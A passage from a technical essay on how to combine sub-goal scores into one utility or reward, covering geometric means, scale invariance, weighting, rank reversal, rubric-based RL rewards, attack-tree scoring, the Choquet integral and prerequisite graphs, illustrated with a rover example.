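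Garrabrant also applies the idea within a single agent. In *respecting your local preferences*, two-thirds of an agent wants to save the world and one-third wants to play video games. If each part's utility is its share of the time, a weighted sum would give all the agent's time to saving the world. A geometric mean with the same weights maximises *s*^(2/3) × (1 − *s*)^(1/3), where *s* is the share spent on saving the world. The maximum is at *s* = 2/3, so each part gets time in proportion to its weight. Neither part can end up with nothing, because that would make the whole score 0. A small gain in sub-goal *i*'s score *xᵢ* raises the logarithm of the mean at a rate of *wᵢ*/*xᵢ*, where *wᵢ* is its weight, so a sub-goal counts for more when its score is low.

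When outcomes are uncertain, the bargain is over expected utilities, which makes it a form of SER. It therefore ranks Diamond's coin toss above giving the good to either person outright, because the geometric mean of the two people's expected utilities is 0.5 for the toss and 0 otherwise. This violates the independence axiom of expected utility, which requires that mixing two options with the same chance of a third leaves their ranking unchanged. Peitler and Schlag note that no social preference satisfying the expected-utility axioms can produce Nash's solution.

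Defenders of geometric rationality accept this, but it exposes the agent to avoidable losses. Before the weather is known, the agent prefers the risky plan to the steady one, 0.5 to 0.4. Once the robot is heading for (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9), the geometric mean is 0.3 either way. If the agent can still switch to the steady plan by giving up 0.01 on each leaf, it will switch and end up with (0.39, 0.39). It could have had (0.4, 0.4) by choosing the steady plan at the start. An agent can avoid this loss by committing to a complete policy in advance, but then it must sometimes carry out a plan that it would reject if it could choose again.

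Another option is to average geometrically over chance as well as over sub-goals. The order of averaging then makes no difference: the risky plan scores 0.3 either way, and the steady plan scores 0.4. Maximising a geometric expectation is the same as maximising an expected logarithm, so when all scores are positive, an agent that does this satisfies Harsanyi's premises, with the logarithm of each score as its utility. But a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of scoring 0 on a single leaf gets an overall score of 0, the same as a plan that is certain to fail on everything.

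## How do weights and scales change the ranking?

Taking logarithms is only one of the relabellings that can change a ranking. Suppose the robot's designer replaces every mapping and sampling score with its square, or with its square root. No plan changes places on any leaf, but with a mean at each level the ranking at the root changes:

| Mapping and sampling scores | A | B | C | D | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
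| Squared | 0.625 | 0.580 | 0.475 | 0.600 | A, D, B, C |
| Unchanged | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.600 | A and B tie, then C and D tie |
| Square roots | 0.774 | 0.787 | 0.704 | 0.600 | B, A, C, D |

Squaring lowers a score of 0.9 by 10% and one of 0.6 by 40%, so it favours plan A's uneven results. On science, averaging the squared scores ranks the plans the same way as the power mean with *p* = 2, and averaging the square roots ranks them the same way as *p* = ½, so choosing a scale for the leaves partly means choosing an aggregator.

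### Which rules survive a change of scale

Whether a relabelling is harmless depends on what the scores measure. On an ordinal scale, any strictly increasing relabelling is as good as the original. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale, since converting to Fahrenheit changes both the unit and the zero. Mass in grams is a ratio scale, since it has a natural zero and only the unit can change.

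Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, survey the aggregators whose comparisons stay the same under any order-preserving relabeling of an ordinal scale. The mean doesn't have this property. It ranks (1, 8) above (3, 5), with means of 4.5 and 4. If we relabel 3 as 4 and 5 as 7, the order of the values is unchanged, but the second pair now ranks higher, with a mean of 5.5 against 4.5.

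The leaves may all share one ordinal scale, for example when a judge grades each of them as poor, fair or good. Marichal and Mesiar give an exact condition for scores in an open interval, such as the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. If a monotone aggregator returns *x* when every input is *x*, its comparisons stay the same under every order-preserving relabelling of the shared scale if and only if it can be written using only the inputs, minimums and maximums. If the order of the inputs must also not matter, the aggregator has to return the score at a fixed rank, such as the lowest, the second lowest or the highest. With an odd number of inputs, the median is one of these options.

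One such rule for the robot is min(return, max(map, sample)). It scores the plans 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and applying the same strictly increasing function to every sub-goal score doesn't change their order. As with the minimum, improving a sub-goal can leave the result unchanged.

Even the minimum fails if each leaf has an ordinal scale of its own. Cubing only the mapping scores lowers B's minimum from 0.6 to 0.216 and leaves A's at 0.3, so A overtakes B. In fact, no numerical rule that uses more than one leaf survives. The argument is short for two leaves with scores strictly between 0 and 1:

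1. Suppose one plan is better on mapping and another is better on sampling. By relabelling the two leaves separately, the designer can turn their scores into those of any other two plans that conflict in the same way.
2. A rule that survives every relabelling must therefore settle all such conflicts alike: mapping always wins, sampling always wins, or the plans always tie.
3. They cannot always tie. Otherwise (0.6, 0.4) would tie with both (0.5, 0.5) and (0.55, 0.6), although the last is better than (0.5, 0.5) on both leaves.
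4. One leaf therefore always wins. The rule either ranks plans by that leaf alone or uses the other leaf to break ties. Breaking ties this way is lexicographic priority, which no real-valued utility function can represent when scores vary continuously.

A product ranks plans the same way when only the units change. For example, measuring the mapped area in hectares instead of square metres divides every plan's product by 10,000. Marichal and Mesiar cite a theorem that if every input has its own ratio scale and the output is also on a ratio scale, the only continuous aggregators are products of powers of the inputs, multiplied by a constant.

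Shifting the zero point of one leaf's scale can reverse the ranking given by a product, although changing the leaf's unit cannot. Suppose the robot multiplies the share of the site it maps by its number of soil cores. Plan A maps 0.9 and collects 3 cores, and plan B maps 0.6 and collects 6, so B leads by 3.6 to 2.7. If the robot already has 5 cores on board and the designer counts those too, A leads by 7.2 to 6.6. In a weighted sum, the extra cores would add the same amount to both totals and leave the ranking unchanged, but changing a leaf's unit would change how much that leaf counts.

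| What can change without changing the meaning | Rules that keep their ranking |
|---|---|
| The spacing of scores, separately on each leaf | A single leaf, or lexicographic priority |
| The spacing of scores, in the same way on all leaves | Minimum, maximum, median and combinations of them |
| The unit of each leaf | Products of powers |
| The zero of each leaf | Weighted sums |
| One unit and one zero that all leaves share | Weighted means, as well as minimum, maximum and median |

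### What a weight refers to

A weight in a sum has no definite meaning until the designer defines scores of 0 and 1. Suppose the designer stretches each leaf's scale so that the worst of the four plans on that leaf scores 0 and the best scores 1. The original scores ran from 0.5 to 1.0 on mapping, from 0.3 to 1.0 on sampling and from 0.2 to 0.8 on return. If the weights stay at 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, as in the nested mean, the totals become 0.700 for A, 0.657 for B, 0.488 for C and 0.500 for D. Both ties disappear, although the designer's preferences haven't changed.

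Swing weighting avoids this by asking about ranges instead of importance in general.

1. Imagine a plan with the worst level on every leaf.
2. Choose the leaf that it would be most valuable to raise from worst to best, and give that swing 100 points.
3. Rate the other swings against it. A swing worth half as much gets 50 points.
4. Divide each leaf's points by the total to get its weight.

A designer whose preferences match the original nested mean values each swing at the sub-goal's original weight times its range, which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for return, 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 for sampling and 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for mapping. Setting the largest swing to 100 points gives the others 58 and 42, and dividing by the total gives weights of about 0.50, 0.29 and 0.21. On the stretched scales, the unrounded weights restore both ties. If a fifth plan widened one of the ranges, the designer would have to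 rate the swings again, unless they had fixed the end points in advance.

Splitting a sub-goal can also change its weight. Suppose the designer replaces "return" with "reach the base" and "arrive undamaged", and each plan scores the same on both as it did on return. Under the flat mean, return's total weight rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Plan D's score drops from 0.733 to 0.60, which moves it from first place to a tie for last. Like the hidden weights from nesting, this shift is easy to overlook because all the leaves still have equal weight.

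People who choose the weights themselves can make a similar mistake. Someone who spreads 100 points over a list tends to give every entry some, so two entries about return get more points in total than one would. Decision analysts call this splitting bias. The swing question provides a check, because raising both new leaves from worst to best must be worth exactly as much as raising the original leaf from worst to best. This check is unnecessary for the minimum, since repeating a score doesn't change the lowest score.

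### Rank reversal in the Analytic Hierarchy Process

The Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, takes its scales from the options being compared. A decision maker compares the options in pairs on each criterion and judges how many times better one is than the other. The method converts these ratios into scores that add up to 1 on each criterion, then takes a weighted sum. In 1983, Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed that adding a copy of one option can reverse the ranking of the original options.

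Their example has three equally weighted criteria. Call the options X, Y and Z:

| Criterion | X | Y | Z | Total | Total with a copy of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 9 | 1 | 11 | 20 |
| Second | 9 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Third | 8 | 9 | 1 | 18 | 27 |

If we divide each score by its criterion's total and average the results, Y beats X by 0.470 to 0.451. When we add the copy of Y, X leads with 0.365, while Y and its copy have 0.289 each. The copy scores 9 on the first criterion, which nearly doubles that criterion's total and nearly halves the value of each point on it. The copy adds only 1 to the total on the second criterion, where X is strongest. In effect, adding the copy shifts weight from the first criterion to the second. Neither ranking violates dominance, because the rule is strictly monotone for any fixed list of options.

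Saaty and Luis Vargas defended such reversals in 1984. They regarded the scores as relative, so an option's worth depends on what else is available, and a copy makes it less distinctive. For example, someone who wants an unusual hat may lose interest in one after seeing a shelf of identical hats. This argument works when the decision maker values scarcity, though a designer could also score distinctiveness as a separate criterion. The defence has little force for the robot, because listing a plan twice doesn't change what the plan would achieve.

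Belton and Gear's remedy was to divide each score by the best score on that criterion instead of by the total. Y then leads X by 0.704 to 0.667, and adding a copy does not change this. But adding an option that scores 18 on the first criterion and 1 on the others halves Y's rescaled score on the first criterion. X then leads Y by 0.648 to 0.537, although the new option comes third. Scales with fixed end points avoid both reversals.

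### Normalising rewards within a group

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often normalise scores within a group too. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a model writes several answers to one prompt, and training makes the better answers more likely. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely, and how strongly. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them and then normalise the total.

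In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) object that adding rewards before normalising them within a group discards information. For example, a model might write two answers, each of which can earn two pass-or-fail rewards. If the answers' totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, although the better answer now earns both rewards. GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding, so the second case gives −1.41 and 1.41. It then normalises across the whole training batch to keep the advantages from growing with the number of rewards.

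The paper also claims that GDPO separates three answers that tie at a total of 1, where two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. With equal weights it does not, because each answer's two normalised rewards are equal and opposite, so they cancel and all three advantages are 0.

Once each reward is normalised, multiplying it by ten no longer changes the result. But an answer's score now depends on the other answers, much as in the Analytic Hierarchy Process. Suppose answer A earns only the first reward, B and C earn only the second, and D earns neither. The first reward is rarer and has a smaller standard deviation. A's advantage is then 0.63 and B's is 0.37. If C earns only the first reward instead, these two advantages swap. Adding the rewards before normalising would have left A and B tied in both groups.

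Liu and colleagues found that GDPO did better than GRPO in most of their comparisons. On tool calling, where a small model was rewarded for correct calls and correct format, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and correct formatting was 80.7% and 76.3%, averaged over five training runs. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for correctness and brevity scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The untrained model scored 29.8%, so GDPO mainly avoided the loss of accuracy that came with shorter answers. GRPO did slightly better with larger models on some easier mathematics benchmarks.

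Liu and colleagues also found that changing a weight can have little effect. They wanted a 7-billion-parameter model to prioritize correctness over staying within a limit of 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They attribute this to a difference in difficulty between the two goals, since the model learned to write short answers much sooner than correct ones.

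Gating the length reward so that it counted only for correct answers worked better. GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the untrained model's 85.6%. With the gate in place, lowering the length reward's weight also steadily relaxed the limit.

### Unequal gains from a judge

A program could check all the rewards in those experiments. For open-ended answers, developers often use a rubric, which is a list of criteria. A judge, usually another language model, scores each answer on each criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the basic reward as a weighted sum of these scores. Equal weights may still give the criteria unequal influence, because the judge may be more decisive about some than others.

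*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference. A judge model answers yes or no to each criterion, and the score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". A criterion's reward gain is the average score of the answers that satisfy it minus the average score of those that do not. With Mistral-7B as the judge on the PointRubric dataset, the gains averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion with twice the average gain has twice the influence on the total, as if it had twice the weight.

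The correct ranking in their study depends only on how many of the *K* criteria each answer satisfies. For an answer *i* that satisfies more criteria than an answer *j*, they split the difference in reward into three parts:

*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ* = *B* + *G* + *E*

- ***B*, the base signal,** is the average gain times the number of extra criteria that *i* satisfies, divided by *K*. It favours *i* whenever the average gain is positive.
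- ***G*, the imbalance term,** adds up how far the gains exceed the average on the criteria that only *i* satisfies, subtracts the same sum for those that only *j* satisfies, and divides by *K*. It can favour either answer.
- ***E*, the residual,** is the part that comes from individual scores above or below the judge's typical score for a satisfied or unsatisfied criterion.

Suppose three criteria have gains of 20, 5 and 5, so the average is 10. Answer *i* satisfies the second and third, and *j* satisfies only the first. Then *B* is 10/3 and *G* is −20/3. Without any residual, *j* wins by 10/3 even though it satisfies fewer criteria and the judge has made no mistake.

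On PointRubric, the raw scores correctly ranked 99.00% of the pairs with a positive *G* and 86.44% of those with a negative *G*. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, the two figures were closer, at 98.08% and 94.25%.

Fan and colleagues gave every criterion the same gain by using the true labels to shift and rescale the scores, so that unsatisfied answers averaged 0 and satisfied answers averaged 1 on each criterion. This removed *G* entirely, but the share of groups that Mistral-7B's scores ranked completely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. With Qwen3.6-27B on a second dataset, whose labels came from a model instead of people, the share fell from 36.99% to 21.95%.

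This happens partly because rescaling also changes the errors. If two criteria have gains of 20 and 2, and the judge's scores are typically off by 4 on both, rescaling both gains to 1 reduces the first error to 0.2 and the second only to 2. The raw sum gave little influence to the second criterion, which the judge could hardly assess. Equalising the gains lets that criterion's errors affect the ranking more.

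The designer's weights didn't reliably help either. PointRubric gives hard criteria a weight of 3 and soft ones a weight of 1. Fan and colleagues used these weights to define the correct ranking, then compared rewards that used them with rewards that used equal weights, across two judges and five ways of transforming the scores. The designer's weights did worse than equal weights in four of the ten comparisons and the same in two. Weights that a small network learned from labelled rankings did better than equal weights in nine of the ten, though some of the gains were small.

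Their alternative limits extreme scores. It divides all the scores in a group into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and moves any score outside these two medians to the nearer one. With Mistral-7B, this raised the share of groups in the correct order from 75.30% to 77.22% on PointRubric. Across both judges and datasets, limiting only the high scores put 1,004 of 1,964 groups in the correct order, compared with 1,007 when both high and low scores were limited. Limiting scores made a larger difference in training. Mistral-7B scored 43.3 on a writing benchmark before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores and 52.2 after training on the limited scores. The trained results are averages over three runs.

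### Inferring quality from the pattern of verdicts

If some verdicts are more informative than others, a reward could weigh them as evidence. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing, where questions differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong students from weak ones. They treat an answer as having a single hidden quality *z*. The probability that it passes criterion *j* is

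Φ(*aⱼ*(*z* − *bⱼ*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *bⱼ* is the criterion's difficulty and *aⱼ* is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality. A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and training updates it as the model's answers change. The reward is the most probable *z*, given all the verdicts and a normal prior distribution centred on 0.

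Yazdani and colleagues prove that this reward respects dominance, meaning that an answer gets a higher reward than another if it passes every criterion the other passes and at least one more. A criterion's difficulty can therefore affect the order of two answers only if each passes a criterion that the other fails.

For example, three criteria might each have a discrimination of 1, with a prior variance of 1. Answer A passes only the first criterion, and answer B passes the other two, which have difficulty 0. If the first criterion has difficulty 3, B leads by 0.75 to 0.51. If it has difficulty 4, A leads by 0.78 to 0.76, because passing such a hard criterion is strong evidence of quality.

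That sensitivity is also a risk, because a judge who wrongly passes an answer on a very hard criterion can greatly raise the answer's reward. Replacing Φ with the logistic function limits the influence of any one verdict, but the method then ranks answers only by the sum of the discriminations of the criteria they pass, as an ordinary weighted sum would, and difficulty no longer affects the order.

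Averaged over four datasets, Qwen3.5-4B satisfied 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria when trained with the method than with GRPO using ordinary rubric points. On two other models, the method was 0.2 points behind and 0.1 points ahead. Each condition had only one training run, so the evidence for better answers is modest. The clearer benefit is that the method needs less judging. It judged only the most informative half of the criteria for each group of answers and stayed within 0.1 points of GRPO with the full rubric on Qwen3.5-4B.

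The method assumes that all the criteria indicate the same underlying quality, and that once this quality is known, one verdict doesn't help predict another. These assumptions are plausible for a list of facts that a good medical answer should include, but they don't suit the robot's root goal, because plan D's excellent science is no evidence of a safe return.

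## How should the score treat sub-goals that depend on one another?

The value of one sub-goal often changes with the score on another. Two photographs of the same rock are partial substitutes, a photograph and a chemical reading of it may be complements, and correct labels are a prerequisite for a useful analysis of a soil core. Competition for time or fuel limits which combinations the robot can achieve but doesn't change their value.

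Sub-goals may also succeed or fail together because they share a part. An agent that overlooks this can compute the wrong score even if the designer valued every outcome correctly.

### A sub-goal with two parents

Suppose the robot has to photograph at least one of two craters. It needs a working camera *s*, and it has to reach either the north crater *x* or the south crater *y*. The goal is therefore

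(*s* and *x*) or (*s* and *y*).

The robot is certain to reach both craters, but the camera works with probability 0.5. An agent that scores the hierarchy from the leaves upward gives each photograph a probability of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it then treats the two photographs as independent, it calculates the chance of getting at least one as 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The true probability is 0.5, because both photographs depend on the same camera.

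This error can reverse a ranking. Under a gentler plan, the robot skips the south crater and the camera works with probability 0.6. The agent correctly scores this plan at 0.6 but chooses the first plan, which is worse. The score still respects dominance because every step of the calculation is monotone, but that doesn't prevent the error here because neither plan dominates the other.

Security engineers face the same problem with attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps joined by "and" and "or". Budde and Stoelinga (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, explain that scoring a true tree from the leaves upward gives the right answer whenever the "and" operation distributes over the "or" operation. To find the cheapest attack, for example, one adds costs at each "and" and takes the lowest cost at each "or". This works because *a* + min(*b*, *c*)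 always equals min(*a* + *b*, *a* + *c*). The calculation visits each node once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the tree.

When two branches share a step, the calculation can count that step twice. For example, suppose an attacker needs (*a* or *b*) and (*b* or *c*), where the steps cost 3, 1 and 4 respectively. Scoring from the bottom up gives min(3, 1) + min(1, 4) = 2, but doing *b* once satisfies both conditions at a cost of 1. The calculation counts *b* twice because it scores each branch separately.

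Budde and Stoelinga prove that finding the smallest successful attack on a graph with shared steps is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on all large graphs of this kind. Their method converts the graph into a binary decision diagram, which considers whether each leaf happens, one at a time. If the attacker does *b*, the attack is complete at a cost of 1. Otherwise the attacker needs both *a* and *c*, at a cost of 7, so the minimum cost is 1. The same approach works for the robot. The camera works with probability 0.5, in which case success is certain, and otherwise success is impossible, so the probability of success is 0.5. A decision diagram merges cases that have the same continuation, so it is often compact, but in the worst case its size grows exponentially with the number of leaves.

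A designer can often avoid much of this work. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, show that if part of a graph connects to the rest only through its own top node, the designer can score that part separately and then treat it as a leaf. For example, if the camera matters only to science, the designer can score science separately and keep the rest of the robot's hierarchy as simple as before.

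They also prove that upward scoring remains exact on shared graphs for some pairs of operations, including the minimum and maximum. Suppose the robot's designer scores each photograph by its weakest requirement and the whole goal by the better photograph. The result is max(min(0.5, 1), min(0.5, 1)) = 0.5, and using the camera's score twice does not distort it. For upward scoring to be exact in general, combining a value with itself must leave it unchanged, and an alternative that only adds requirements to another must not affect the result. The second condition matters when an attacker can succeed with *a* alone or with *a* and *b* together. If *a* has difficulty 1 and *b* has difficulty 2, taking the maximum at every node gives 2, although the attacker never needs *b*.

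### Scoring overlapping groups

Instead of giving each composite goal a score that stands on its own, a designer can score overlapping groups of sub-goals and add the results:

*u* = *f*₁(*Z*₁) + … + *fₖ*(*Zₖ*)

Each *Z* is a group of sub-goals, and one sub-goal may belong to several groups. This is a generalised additive utility. The earlier robot example has this form. Its map was worth *cp* and its sampling was worth *ps*, where *c* is coverage, *p* is photographs and *s* is soil cores. One group is coverage and photographs, and the other is photographs and soil cores. Neither composite goal was separable, but the total is still a sum of two simple terms, *cp* + *ps*.

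Bacchus and Grove prove that a utility has this form exactly when the agent is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities within every group. For example, the robot's designer may care whether good coverage comes with good photographs, but once the probabilities within both groups are fixed, any remaining correlation between coverage and soil cores doesn't matter to the designer.

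This form can require far fewer numbers than scoring every combination separately. Ten pass-or-fail sub-goals have 1,024 possible combinations. If each sub-goal interacts only with its neighbours in a chain, there are nine overlapping pairs with four combinations each, so the designer needs only 36 numbers. To calculate expected utility, the agent needs only the probabilities of each pair's four combinations.

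The form gives the right answer for the camera too. If *s*, *x* and *y* equal 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value of getting at least one photograph is

*u* = *sx* + *sy* − *sxy*.

Each of the three terms has an expected value of 0.5. Two are added and one is subtracted, so the total is 0.5. The earlier calculation was wrong because it subtracted 0.25, the chance that both photographs would succeed if they were independent.

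In *An Optimization Framework for Interdependent Planning Goals*, Estlin and Gaines (2002) chose science goals for a team of simulated NASA rovers by adding the values of the individual goals a plan completes and a bonus or penalty for each listed combination it completes. In one example, four observations around the same rock are worth 12, 15, 10 and 12 separately, with a bonus of 60 for completing all four. One of them, a photograph worth 10 on its own, therefore adds 70 to the score if it completes the set.

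The same example includes three spectrometer readings of one type of rock, each worth 10, with a penalty of 5 for every pair. Estlin and Gaines describe two or more readings as worth less than one, but under their numbers, one reading is worth 10 and two or three are worth a total of 15. For two readings to be worth less than one, the penalty would have to exceed 10, and the utility would no longer be monotone.

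One experiment compared three versions of a planner on 30 random problems, with five runs on each. The version that considered combinations of goals scored significantly higher than both the version that considered only the goals' separate values and the version that added goals at random. The three did not differ significantly in planning time or in the number of goals achieved. The version that used separate values did worst, and for part of each run it was significantly behind random choice. It tended to skip close-up spectrometer readings, which were worth little alone but a great deal when combined with a long-range image.

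The experiment scored all three versions with the combination bonuses, although only one version used them to choose goals. It therefore shows how much ignoring known dependencies lowers the score, but not whether the bonuses were right. All the tested combinations were pairs of goals worth more together than separately. Larger combinations could be harder for this planner because it adds one goal at a time, so a bonus for four goals can affect its choice only when three of them are already in the plan.

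*Planning with Goal Utility Dependencies* (Do, Benton and colleagues, 2007) brought generalised additive utilities to oversubscription planning and compared two planners. One converts the problem to integer programming and can guarantee how close its plan is to the best one. The other uses heuristic search and scales much better to large problems.

Adding up groups makes it harder to check that the utility is monotone. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, give the example

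*u* = *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₃ + max(*x*₁, *x*₂).

For non-negative scores, *u* never falls when one of them rises. But the same function can also be written as

*u* = 2*x*₂ + *x*₁(*x*₃ + 1) − min(*x*₁, *x*₂),

and the last term falls when both of its scores rise. A single term therefore doesn't reliably show what its group is worth, because a different way of splitting the same total could give that group a different term.

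Their main result applies when every group contains at most two sub-goals and each sub-goal has finitely many levels. Any monotone total can then be split into terms that are also monotone and never negative. A designer can therefore require each term to be monotone without excluding any monotone utility of this kind. This makes the number of conditions to check grow with the square of the number of sub-goals instead of exponentially.

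### The Choquet integral

The Choquet integral is a monotone aggregator that can represent both complements and substitutes. It replaces the weights of an average with a capacity *μ*, which assigns every set of sub-goals a value equal to the composite goal's utility when the sub-goals in that set score 1 and the rest score 0. The empty set has value 0, the full set has value 1, and adding a sub-goal to a set never lowers its value.

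For two sub-goals with *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂, the Choquet integral is

*C* = *x*₁ + (*x*₂ − *x*₁) · *μ*(2).

When *x*₁ is the lower score, both sub-goals reach it, so the part up to *x*₁ counts in full. Only the second sub-goal reaches the part between *x*₁ and *x*₂, so that part is weighted by the value assigned to the second sub-goal alone. If *x*₂ is lower, the two sub-goals swap roles.

Suppose mapping alone and sampling alone have the same value *μ*. Plan B scores 0.6 on both, so its science score is 0.6 whatever *μ* is. Plan A scores 0.9 on mapping and 0.3 on sampling, so its science score is 0.3 + 0.6*μ*:

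| Value of mapping alone or sampling alone | A's science score | B's science score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | The minimum |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.60 | Complements |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | The ordinary average |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.60 | Substitutes |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | The maximum |

The formula for two sub-goals can also be written as

*C* = *μ*(1)*x*₁ + *μ*(2)*x*₂ + (1 − *μ*(1) − *μ*(2)) · min(*x*₁, *x*₂).

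This resembles the form that Keeney derived for gambles, with the minimum in place of the product.

With more sub-goals, the calculation starts with the lowest score and adds each further rise, multiplied by the value of the set of sub-goals that share it. This method can represent preferences that no weighted sum can. Grabisch and Labreuche describe a school that evaluates students on mathematics, physics and languages, in that order. The school ranks marks of (40, 90, 60) above (40, 60, 90), because a student who is weak in mathematics should make up for it in physics. But it ranks (80, 60, 90) above (80, 90, 60), because a student who is strong in mathematics benefits more from languages. A weighted sum can't produce both rankings, because the mathematics marks cancel out of each comparison.

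A capacity with the following values can:

| Set | Value |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.4 |
| Physics | 0.4 |
| Languages | 0.3 |
| Mathematics and physics | 0.5 |
| Mathematics and languages | 0.9 |
| Physics and languages | 0.8 |

The first student scores 40 + 20 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.4 = 68, and the second scores 65. When the mathematics mark is higher, the student who is better at languages scores 60 + 20 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.3 = 81, and the other scores 74. In this example, mathematics and physics are substitutes, with a combined weight of only 0.5, and mathematics and languages are complements.

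The method orders sub-goals by score, so the scores need a common scale. A mapping score of 0.6 must represent the same level of achievement as a sampling score of 0.6. Generalised additive utilities don't require a common scale. A capacity for ten sub-goals also needs 1,022 values, though allowing interactions only between pairs reduces this to 55 coefficients.

### Soft prerequisites in a rubric

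When a judge scores a language model's answer against a rubric, some criteria often depend on others. An answer may earn points for using evidence well even though it has the facts wrong, or lose points for omitting a medical caveat even though it gave no medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, call this false credit propagation. It can happen even when the judge assesses each criterion correctly, because a flat weighted sum ignores how the criteria depend on one another.

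Their method, GEAR, arranges the criteria in a graph without cycles. Links run from a parent, the condition, to a child, the criterion that depends on it. The judge gives each criterion *i* a score *pᵢ*, which GEAR treats as the probability that the criterion holds. Each link has a retention factor *λ*, the share of the child's probability that remains if the parent does not hold:

- 0.6 for a weak prerequisite
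- 0.2 for a strong prerequisite
- 0 for an activation link, where the child applies only if the parent holds

GEAR starts with criteria that have no parents and keeps their scores unchanged. It then works through the rest in order, computing

*qᵢ* = *pᵢ* × the product, over all parents *j*, of (*qⱼ* + (1 − *qⱼ*)*λⱼᵢ*).

Suppose the parent "states the facts correctly" has a score of 0.2, and its child "uses the evidence well" has a score of 0.9. With a strong prerequisite, the child's adjusted score is

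0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.324.

A flat sum would use 0.9, and a hard gate would use 0. The final reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores divided by the total of the positive weights. Penalties have negative weights.

This update also has a shared-leaf problem. It is exact when a child has one parent or when its parents are independent, but it can be wrong when they are dependent. Suppose a child needs two parents, and both hold exactly when a third criterion does, which has probability 0.5. If the child's own score is 1 and all the links are activation links, the update gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the true probability is 0.5. Such errors were small on the study's rubrics. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the rewards differed from the exact ones by 0.0042 on average. Of the dependent criteria, 70% had only one parent.

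Lv and colleagues had a language model build each graph from the prompt and rubric before it saw any answers. They then trained two models on medical, writing and legal tasks, changing only the aggregation rule. A larger judge that took no part in the training scored the results. The table gives averages over three runs with Qwen2.5-7B, along with two measures of how each rule handles links:

| Rule | Average benchmark score | Leaked credit | Supported credit kept |
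|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 66.4 | 0.0922 | 100% |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 0 | 19% |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 0.0032 | 27% |

Leaked credit is how much a child still contributes, as a reward or a penalty, when the judge supports the child but not its parent. It is given as an average share of the rubric's positive weight. The last column gives the share of the child's original score that remains on links where the judge supports both. With Llama-3.1-8B, the benchmark averages followed the same pattern, at 66.6 for the flat sum, 64.1 for hard gates and 73.9 for GEAR.

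GEAR reduced leaked credit by 96.5%, but this measure relies on the same graphs and judge scores that GEAR uses to compute its rewards. It therefore shows that GEAR suppresses the credit it is designed to suppress, but not whether that credit was undeserved. On 300 cases labelled by people who had not seen the methods' results, GEAR lowered the leak from 0.082 to 0.010 and kept 65% of the supported credit, while hard gates kept 23%.

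Suppressing credit does not by itself explain the higher benchmark scores. When Lv and colleagues rewired the links at random, keeping their number and types, the average fell to 65.6, slightly below the flat sum. With the original links but one retention factor for all of them, the average was 70.0. Making suppression much stronger reduced leaked credit further but lowered the average to 68.0.

A designer can get part of the benefit without a graph by writing the condition into the criterion, as Wellman and Doyle suggested for the raincoat. Adding the same conditions to each dependent criterion and using a flat sum raised the average across both models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR.

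Human auditors checked 180 links and judged 91.7% of them valid, and 87.3% of the valid links had the right type. The auditors did not look for missing links, so the audit doesn't show how many dependencies the graphs omit. In a separate blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred the GEAR-trained model's answer in 72.9% of the pairs that were not ties. They judged how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether the facts were correct.

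The method also covers only some kinds of dependence. A parent can reduce a child's contribution but never increase it beyond the judge's original score. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that GEAR therefore cannot represent alternatives, compensation between criteria or mutually exclusive criteria. The method also uses the same retention factor for every link of a given type, and the judge's scores may not be accurate probabilities.

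### When meeting a criterion lowers the score

Lv and colleagues describe their links as monotone because raising a parent's probability never lowers a child's. The total can still fall when the parent's probability rises, since the child may be a penalty.

Suppose "gives clinical advice" earns 2 points and activates a penalty of 5 points for omitting a necessary caveat. The judge gives the penalty a probability of 0.8. If *q* is the probability that the answer gives clinical advice, the total is

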